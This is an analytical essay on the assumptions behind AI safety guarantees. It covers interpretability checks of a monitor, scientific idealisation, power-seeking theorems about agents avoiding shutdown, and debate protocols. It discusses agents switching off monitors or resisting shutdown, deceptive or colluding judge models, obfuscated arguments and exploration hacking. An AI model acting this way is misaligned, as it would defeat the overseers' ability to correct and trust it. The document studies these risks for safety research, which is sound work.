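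David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that an implementation has to divide the system into parts whose causal relations match those in the program, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction doesn't solve Putnam's problem if any invertible map is allowed. Under five conditions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least when interventions only swap in values that real inputs produce. The network must solve the task, have enough room for the algorithm's variables, and give different activations for different inputs in every layer. Every output must also be reachable from every layer, and the set of possible inputs must be countable.

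The last two conditions suggest why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can use them to compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. If every output is reachable, the map can also send each swapped state to some activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to encode the input and turn the activations the map selects into an output.

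Sutter and colleagues found that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, while flexible non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The non-linear maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to pick the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per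 cent throughout training, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps.

On the pairs task, none of the maps scored much above 50 per cent for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object, probably because the non-linear map was too small. The language-model map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

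Strange maps are less of a problem for programmers who use refinement. Abadi and Lamport require people to agree beforehand on how to read the visible states. For example, the bits 1111100 mean −3 in one convention and −4 in another, so people need to know the convention to tell whether a register containing them meets a specification that asks for −3. Once the reading is fixed, any valid refinement mapping, however contrived, proves that the visible behaviour is correct. But someone who studies a neural network usually wants to know what happens inside it and how it will behave on untried inputs, and a contrived map that fits a sample of runs is not evidence of either.

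### The linear representation assumption

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear maps. A rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers, which leaves little room for storing answers. The Pythia results partly support this restriction. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may perform some of the computation itself.

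The restriction is appropriate only if the network stores its variables in a form that linear maps can recover. This is the linear representation assumption, which is itself a bridging assumption. If the company's monitor computes O but stores it in some other form, no linear map will recover O, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the monitor doesn't compute it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the assumption. The strong version is that networks represent all their features as directions in activation space, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers in an addition problem as a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a feature that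 isn't represented as a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. They knew about the circular representations of days, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out that plane even though no single direction represents the day. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of versions that differ in which representations they treat as the same. An engineer who relies on the hypothesis therefore has to say which version their argument depends on.

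The choice of feature also matters. A small language model trained on the board game Othello seemed at first to store the board non-linearly, because linear classifiers trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers trained them to identify whether a piece belonged to the player about to move.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the assumption for one model, one place in the network, one feature and one distribution of inputs. The model represents the feature linearly if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh(x) + b predicts the feature with an average error of at most ε, where h(x) is the activations on input x. A separate claim is that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. Both claims can be false, which makes them testable. Many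 papers that Lee and colleagues reviewed assume linearity to justify their methods, sometimes citing results about other layers or features.

### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing else. Suppose the neuron equals −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another activation, which controls the verb, equals −0.5 for both. If that second activation were positive, the model would produce a plural verb.

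The map could also use the sum and the difference of the two activations as its coordinates, which is a rotation by 45 degrees and a change of scale. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". If we swap the sum from "woman" into the run on "man" and keep the difference (the verb activation minus the gender activation) at 0.5, the verb activation becomes (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the model writes a plural verb. The swap makes the model appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the map created that connection by combining the two activations in one coordinate.

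The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if nothing in the model connects the two. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. Its experiments found the false gender rule in a real Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates.

They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A benchmark suggests that such a model might carry a one from the units to the tens. Rotations alone had failed to find this carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map found a version that passed the swap test. In that test, for example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to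 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. The model apparently did not need the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

An engineer could run several of these checks on the monitor. Applying the same kind of map to an untrained copy would show how much the map can achieve by itself. Deleting the supposed O variable would show whether the monitor depends on it. Fitting the map on some types of command and testing it on others would show whether the interpretation holds beyond the examples used to find it.

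Geiger and colleagues give most weight to this last kind of evidence. They accept that even a contrived map can count as an implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the system. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations, and they cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. They expect the right restriction on maps to depend on the kind of system and task. Evidence that one network stores a variable linearly may not apply to a network with different training data or a different design, so a company that replaces its monitor would have to test the assumption again.

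## Which false assumptions are harmless

Nearly every formal model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false. The lift calculation, for example, treats the cable as rigid, although real cables stretch. This is an idealisation, a deliberately false assumption that makes a system easier to analyse. Engineers build safe lifts this way, so to refute an argument that uses a false assumption, a critic has to show that the falsehood affects the conclusion, not only that the assumption is false.

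### Judging a theory by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of false assumptions in a 1953 essay on method. Critics had called economic theory unrealistic, for instance because it treated business owners as if they calculated the most profitable price for everything they sold. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. He added that important theories must have unrealistic assumptions, because they explain a great deal while ignoring most of the circumstances.

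Friedman gave the example of a falling object, which in a vacuum falls ½gt² in t seconds. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather at the same pressure. It also fails for a ball that falls from 30,000 to 20,000 feet, where the air is much thinner, because the ball has time to pick up speed and air resistance grows with speed. So we can't judge whether the formula is usable from how far the pressure is from zero. We have to drop objects and check its predictions.

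Friedman also argued that we should expect firms to behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their owners are thinking, because firms that fall far short tend to lose money and disappear.

But a theory can pass Friedman's test for bad reasons. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes an example from the economist Tony Lawson. If all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white, then all polar bears are white. The conclusion is right, but the same assumptions give the wrong colour for a black dog that eats snow.

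This is a serious problem for safety guarantees, because people want them for situations they haven't observed. The company might watch its agent complete 10,000 ordinary tasks as a theory predicts. If the agent never had a chance to switch off its monitor, none of those tasks tested the theory's prediction about whether it would. If a wrong prediction would be a disaster, the company can't safely collect the missing evidence. Friedman's point about firms doesn't help much. Training removes behaviour that scores badly, as markets remove firms that lose money, but it puts no such pressure on behaviour in situations that never come up in training.

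Friedman accepted part of this. In Friedman's view, a hypothesis includes the circumstances in which its formula works, and success for one purpose gives only some extra confidence for another. Even with these limits, the defence shows that nobody can dismiss a guarantee merely by pointing out that a human engineer is not really a function. Developers can test some of a theory's consequences safely, for example by giving the agent a dummy monitor on an isolated computer, but they then have to assume that the agent would treat a real monitor the same way.

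A broader theory, where one exists, can reveal the error in advance. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, considers an object that falls from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. If the resistance is proportional to speed, the object's speed after t seconds is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where k measures the resistance. Someone who ignores the resistance will use gt. If k is 0.01 per second, gt is 1 per cent too high after two seconds and 33 per cent too high after a minute, and anyone who knows k can work this out without dropping anything. Guarantees about AI systems seldom come with an error formula like this. The bounds for an engineer who is close to the class F but outside it are an attempt to supply one.

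### Three things an assumption can mean

Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. An economist who writes "assume that the government's budget is balanced" could mean any of the following:

- Negligibility assumption: whether the budget is balanced makes no detectable difference to what the economist is studying.
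- Domain assumption: the theory applies only when the budget is balanced.
- Heuristic assumption: the economist will pretend for now that the budget is balanced, and drop the pretence later.

According to Musgrave, Friedman's claim that better theories have less realistic assumptions is false for all three kinds of assumption. Someone who uses ½gt² for a ball dropped from a roof is claiming, correctly, that the air makes no relevant difference, not that there is no air. An unrealistic domain assumption makes a theory less useful. For example, a theory that applies only to balanced budgets can't be tested in a country that never balances its budget. A heuristic assumption is useful if it leads to something more accurate. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another, and astronomers had to include it as observations improved.

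Musgrave also suspected that an assumption could change from one kind to another under criticism without anyone noticing. This could easily happen with the company's monitor, whose guarantee requires the training commands and the future commands to come from the same distribution. At first the company may mean that the differences between programmers' commands and the agent's don't matter. If a week of checking the agent's commands refuted this, the company could restrict the guarantee to commands like the programmers', which is reasonable but means that it no longer covers the agent. Or the company could call the assumption a simplification that later research will remove, in which case it has no guarantee yet. Either way, its safety case would be misleading if it still quoted an error rate of 1 per cent.

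The philosopher Uskali Mäki, whose work Caamaño Alegre discusses, argues that an idealisation can be useful even if it is permanent and its effects are not negligible. In his view, a scientist may leave out every cause but one to learn what that cause does by itself. Such a model can reveal a real tendency even if other causes interfere so much in practice that the model predicts nothing. This is a good defence of a model meant to explain something, but it is less helpful for a guarantee, which has to hold despite the interference.

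### Limits that behave unlike every finite case

Many proofs about AI systems concern a limit, such as infinitely many training examples or debaters with unlimited computing power. Norton distinguishes two ways to use such a limit. An approximation describes the real system inexactly. An idealisation, in his narrower sense, is a different system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the real one.

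Norton's examples from geometry show why the difference matters. Cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and inserting a cylinder between the halves makes a capsule. As the cylinder gets longer, the ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a very long capsule.

If we instead stretch the sphere into a longer and longer ellipsoid, its shape again approaches the infinite cylinder, but its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for long ellipsoids would therefore give an answer about 15 per cent too low, however long they were. Sometimes there is no limiting system. The ratio for an ordinary sphere of radius r is 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows, but there is no infinitely large sphere, because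 its surface would be infinitely far from its centre.

Treating a physical system as infinite can also introduce behavior that the finite system doesn't have. A finite row of masses joined by springs stays still if it starts at rest and nothing disturbs it. Norton shows that in an infinite row the masses can start moving spontaneously, which violates the conservation of energy.

Applying a theorem about an infinite system to a large finite one requires a further argument. A theorem that bounds the error for any given amount of data or computing power is much easier to use, because developers can plug in the amount they have.

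### Results that several false models share

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed another way to find out which idealisations matter. Biologists can study one question with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

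*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates this with a model of predators and prey. Prey multiply at a rate r, predators die at a rate m, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The ratio of predators to prey, averaged over time, is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so prey become more common relative to predators. If we add a limit on how many prey the land can support, the populations no longer oscillate as they did, but the pesticide still makes prey relatively more common.

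Other results are fragile. In some models, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. Levins pointed out that extra deaths from an outside predator can reverse this. Suppose an environment can support 1,000 animals and outside predators kill 10 per cent of the population per year. In the standard equation for limited growth, the population settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/r), where r is the yearly growth rate when the population is small. That gives 500 animals if r is 0.2 and 800 if r is 0.5, so faster breeding leads to a larger population.

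Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's method in 1993. As Weisberg explains, they argued that if biologists know at least one of the models is true, a result that all the models share must be true. But if biologists know that every model is false, as they usually do, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement is no evidence for the result.

Levins replied that biologists use observation when they choose the central assumption and again when they test the predictions. Weisberg similarly treats the shared result as conditional. It will follow if a real system has the structure that the models share and nothing else interferes. The claim that the system has that structure is a bridging assumption, and someone still has to find out whether it is true.

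Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement between models can seem like stronger evidence than it is. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them almost certainly weighs about that much, because the person's weight causes the readings. Animals don't cause the equations that describe them to agree in this way. Agreement between models can therefore help show which simplifications a result doesn't depend on, but not whether the assumptions all the models share are true. Sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's assumptions to see whether its conclusion changes, has the same limitation for any assumption that nobody varies.

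### An argument for danger: the power-seeking theorems

Arguments that AI systems are dangerous need bridging assumptions as much as arguments that they are safe do. One well-known argument for danger starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying in operation and having resources, are useful for almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), published at a conference in 2021.

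Their model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward function R that gives each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for γ times as much if it comes one step later. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

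Suppose an agent must either accept shutdown, which leads to a final state S, or stay on and choose among three other final states, A, B and C. It remains in the final state forever and cares only about its average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to S in 6 of them and to A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is best in three-quarters of the cases, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, staying on also leads to more POWER, 3/4 compared with 1/2.

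The theorems generalise this count. If the outcomes available after one action include a rearranged copy of those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. An action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal, so this result is not true by definition. In an example in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is more likely to be optimal.

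Anyone applying the theorems to a real AI system has to defend several assumptions. Musgrave's distinctions help show what kind of defence each one needs.

| Assumption | Kind | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state of its environment | Heuristic | Real agents see only part of it |
| The agent acts optimally | Heuristic | Trained networks make mistakes |
| The agent is patient | Domain | An agent may prefer a quick reward |
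| One action leaves a larger set of outcomes | Domain | The count depends on how we describe the outcomes |
| The way developers choose and train goals doesn't favour shutdown | Negligibility | Developers may train agents to accept shutdown |

The patience assumption can fail even for an agent with a fairly high discount factor. Suppose S gives a reward of 0.5 per step from the start and A gives 0.9, but the agent needs 100 steps to reach A and earns nothing on the way. With a γ of 0.99, the delay makes A worth the equivalent of about 0.33 per step, so the agent accepts shutdown. With a γ of 0.999, A is worth about 0.81 and the agent stays on.

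The number of outcomes depends on how finely we distinguish them. Suppose the agent can leave any of five messages before it shuts down, and we count each message as a different final state. Then there are eight final states, and staying on is best in only three-eighths of the rearrangements. An agent that stays on can usually send messages too, so the original assumption may well be right, but it is a claim about both the environment and a particular way of describing it.

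The last assumption matters most. The theorems count reward functions, but these counts aren't probabilities, because developers don't choose goals at random. If developers successfully train an agent to accept shutdown, its goal is among the minority of reward functions that favor accepting it, and the theorems are still correct.

### Extensions to less ideal agents

Later work relaxed the two heuristic assumptions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the comparison of POWER to policies that fall short of the best possible value by at most ε. In the shutdown example, an agent that loses at most 0.1 of its average reward still has a POWER of at least 0.65 after staying on, compared with at most 0.5 after shutdown. But such an agent might accept shutdown whenever S is almost as good as the best alternative, so a result about POWER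 isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumptions of optimality and full observation. They ask only whether changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the procedure from A to B, and five of the six numbers lead to B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

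The procedure with six settings has no goals or intelligence, so this result covers far more systems than the original one. For the same reason, it can't predict what a particular system will do unless we know how the setting was chosen. For a neural network, much of that choice happens during training.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent has learned a goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and they consider all such goals. The agent then chooses whether to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, but the agent can return repeatedly to some other states.

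Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a goal assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 0.05 to a state the agent can stay in. Staying there forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 0.05 and staying is worth 1,000, so the agent avoids shutdown. With a high enough discount factor, swapping the rewards turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The swap doesn't always work in the other direction, because a goal that assigns 10 to shutdown and 1 to the other state favours staying on both before and after it.

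The argument works only if the swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. Developers who included realistic shutdown decisions in the training data could rule out many of the swapped goals. To conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, we must also assume that training doesn't favour goals that accept shutdown. Networks may generalise in ways that make some goals much more likely than others, and we can't tell which by counting goals.

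In a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Turner questioned an earlier step. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change a network, but the resulting network need not aim at reward. If it doesn't, the optimal policy for a reward function may be a poor model of an agent trained on it.

The agreement between the original theorems and their extensions is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on perfect optimality. But they all count goals or settings, so their agreement can't show that such a count predicts what training produces. Orzack and Sober identified this limitation in Levins's method.

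### What the critics dispute

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). Gallow found that rational choice favours actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or keep more choices open. Gallow found no similar tendency towards the other items on a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies that do exist support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

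David Thorstad argued in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024) that the leading theorems face several challenges. Thorstad has also stressed that showing power is useful to many agents does not show that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. In the shutdown example, an agent that keeps three options open has more POWER than one that has shut down, but it may have taken nothing from anyone.

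*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against such doubts, arguing that the idea contains some truth but often doesn't help to predict behaviour. For example, an agent may have to choose between more money and more information, and neither may count as more power than the other in any sense that is useful for nearly all goals. The idea is more helpful for prediction if one option would give the agent absolute or nearly absolute power. Whether an AI system will ever have such an option depends partly on what its developers allow it to control.

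## Assumptions about human judges in debate

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge decides who won, and the training process rewards the winner. Supporters hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

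Suppose the company's agent writes 10,000 lines of new software, far more than the engineer has time to read. A second AI system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The agent defends the function by explaining it step by step. The second system disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the agent quotes the library's documentation. The second system replies that the company runs a different version of the library, which the engineer can check in a minute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how a debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one.

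Kosoy's argument requires an engineer who is safe on every proposal, whereas debate requires an engineer who answers small questions correctly and rules under which those answers lead to correct answers to large questions. Theorists have mostly worked on the rules.

### From unlimited debaters to realistic ones

The 2018 model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, by watching two perfect debaters, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

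For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a computation of 2^100 steps ends in "yes". She has to state what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and the other debater, Bob, chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

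But Alice has to carry out 2^99 steps, more than 10^29, to state the halfway contents. No real AI system could do this, so the theorem doesn't apply to any debate that a developer could run.

Beth Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 that this assumption had hidden a serious problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test x and learn that it is not prime. But to win, Bob has to keep choosing a range that contains a factor, which amounts to factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, meaning one that both debaters know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw. Such arguments also appeared in Barnes's experiments.

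*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater does only slightly more work than the task itself requires, and the number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But there has to be an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. For the 10,000 lines of software, the agent would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer every possible criticism in advance.

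This theory represents the human by a human-judgement oracle, a function that takes a question and returns a person's answer. The judge consults the oracle by having a human rater answer the question, while a debater, which is an AI system, consults it by predicting the rater's answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this may overestimate how accurately AI systems can make such predictions. They also left open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

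They did allow for people who disagree or change their minds. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts a 3/4 probability that a rater would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a number K such that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows like K² and does not depend on the argument's length, but even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge sample a disputed step about 20 million times. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

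### Arguments that survive small errors

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of debate, that debaters can go straight to the disputed point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to keep this advantage without rewarding obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives their probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim, states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and is rewarded in proportion to his error.

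Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither debater can find.

The price is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by expressing a little doubt about every sub-claim. An honest Alice needs an argument with stability, the property that small errors in the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it with a number ρ. Suppose each answer to a sub-claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

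P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε. A proof with 20 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 20, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to a 20 per cent chance that the proof fails. A conclusion that rests on a large majority of many studies has a much smaller ρ.

The main theorem also requires that Alice can answer every sub-claim in the argument. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, and training has come close enough to an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. Here ε sets the accuracy and is different from the earlier ε. "Nearly all" means that each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. For 95 per cent accuracy with a ρ of 4 and five levels, each condition can fail on only about one question in 410,000.

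The definition of stability changed after Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found that the main theorem was wrong. The first version limited how much the probability of a sub-claim could change given the answers to the others. The July 2026 version instead limits the overall probability of each sub-claim. A developer who had tested arguments for stability in the original sense would have been testing the wrong condition.

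### Checking papers at random

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain it with the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support the claim.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. After 16 independent picks, the chance of catching at least one lie is about 99 per cent.

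If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie can make a false claim look true. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The new protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately.

The sensitivity measure, fractional block sensitivity, works for any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. When Alice claims 66 papers, any overturning set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When Alice claims 50, an error in any one of them can overturn the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob chooses a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's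 errors overturn the conclusion, he finds one with probability at least 1/ρ.

If the sub-claim is still too hard for a person to judge, Alice breaks it down further. After d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and 293 runs are enough to catch a false claim with 99 per cent probability. The full tree would have 99³ final questions, or nearly a million. With a ρ of 50 and the same three levels, Bob would need about 576,000 runs.

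This guarantee holds for every question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Bob also doesn't need to know Alice's strategy, since the same recipe works against any strategy she uses. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The protocol can still reject a true claim. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest Alice loses unless there is a less sensitive argument. Li and colleagues find this reasonable, because people should distrust an argument that combines many uncertain judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. But the restriction excludes much ordinary reasoning. In the 2018 debate about a long computation, both halves had to be right, so ρ was 2 at each level. With 100 levels, if Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he catches the error with probability 1/2^100.

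### Why treating the judge as a black box limits debate

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. A checker that is right with 99 per cent probability, whether the claim is true or false, must consult the oracle at least 0.98 × ρ^d times. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 63 consultations. The count includes answers that Bob predicts as well as those a person gives, so the bound covers the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

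The example of 50 papers out of 99 shows why. Suppose a checker has looked at 40 of the 50 and found them all sound. The claim is true if the other ten are sound and false if any of them isn't, and the checker has seen nothing that distinguishes the two cases. The proof extends this to any argument by finding answers that would overturn the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to ask about.

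This works only because the oracle is a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask it questions but know nothing else about how it produces its answers, so one answer implies nothing about another. Real human judgement has more structure. For example, someone who rejects one paper because its sample was too small will probably reject others for the same reason, and a protocol that could rely on this might need fewer checks.

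To go beyond the limit, theorists therefore have to assume more about people. In classical interactive proofs, verifiers gain a great deal from access to the details of the computation they check. Li and colleagues doubt that this method will carry over, since someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement. They note a 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses algebraic structure in the oracle, but there is no obvious reason to expect human answers to have it. A weaker regularity might be enough, though nobody has yet proposed one that is both believable and strong enough to prove a theorem.

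### The assumptions in a debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (2025), gives the most complete list of what debate requires. The sketch is about a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for research. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company keeps training the agent through debate for as long as it is in use.

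The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play means that most answers are correct, the error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Because of the last claim, the argument can assume less about the judges, who don't have to be perfect as long as the agent would need many bad actions to sabotage the research.

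The second claim can't rest on a direct comparison with the truth, because the company wants to use debate on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with M, an ideal computation that nobody would ever run. M produces every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and asks a judge about every path through them. If each of six turns allowed ten moves, there would be a million paths. A real debate follows only one, but skilled debaters choose their moves by anticipating the others, so that path is evidence about M's result, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who would win most games.

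This divides the problem in two. A theorem about the protocol should show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. A separate argument has to show that M's answers are usually true, and most of the assumptions about people are part of this second argument. Buhl and colleagues list defeaters, or reasons why these assumptions might be false.

| Assumption | Evidence proposed | Reasons for doubt |
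|---|---|---|
| Breaking questions into sub-claims leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Some knowledge comes from experience and is hard to put into deductive steps; a debater may use a word in different senses in different sub-claims |
| Human judgement has bounded systematic error | Trial debates | Results on questions with known answers may not carry over to others; people may have unknown biases; nobody knows how much error is acceptable |
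| A simulated judge matches the human judgement it imitates | Tests of whether the judge model is able to deceive | The judge model may misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent |
| Small errors don't change M's answer | None; box left empty | Important questions may lack stable arguments |
| If training settles on the wrong behaviour, exploration hacking is the main cause | None; box left empty | Training may get stuck for other reasons, or a model may manipulate it |

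Training needs far more judgements than people can provide, so developers train a model to simulate human judges. This requires separate assumptions about human judgement and about the simulation. A perfect simulation of biased people would satisfy the assumption about simulation but violate the one about human judgement. A simulation could also be accurate on ordinary questions but easy to fool with arguments that no person would accept.

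Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, since they expect random ones to average out over training. For example, if judges are sometimes tired, both debaters lose some debates they should have won, but if judges tend to believe whoever sounds more confident, training teaches the debaters to sound confident.

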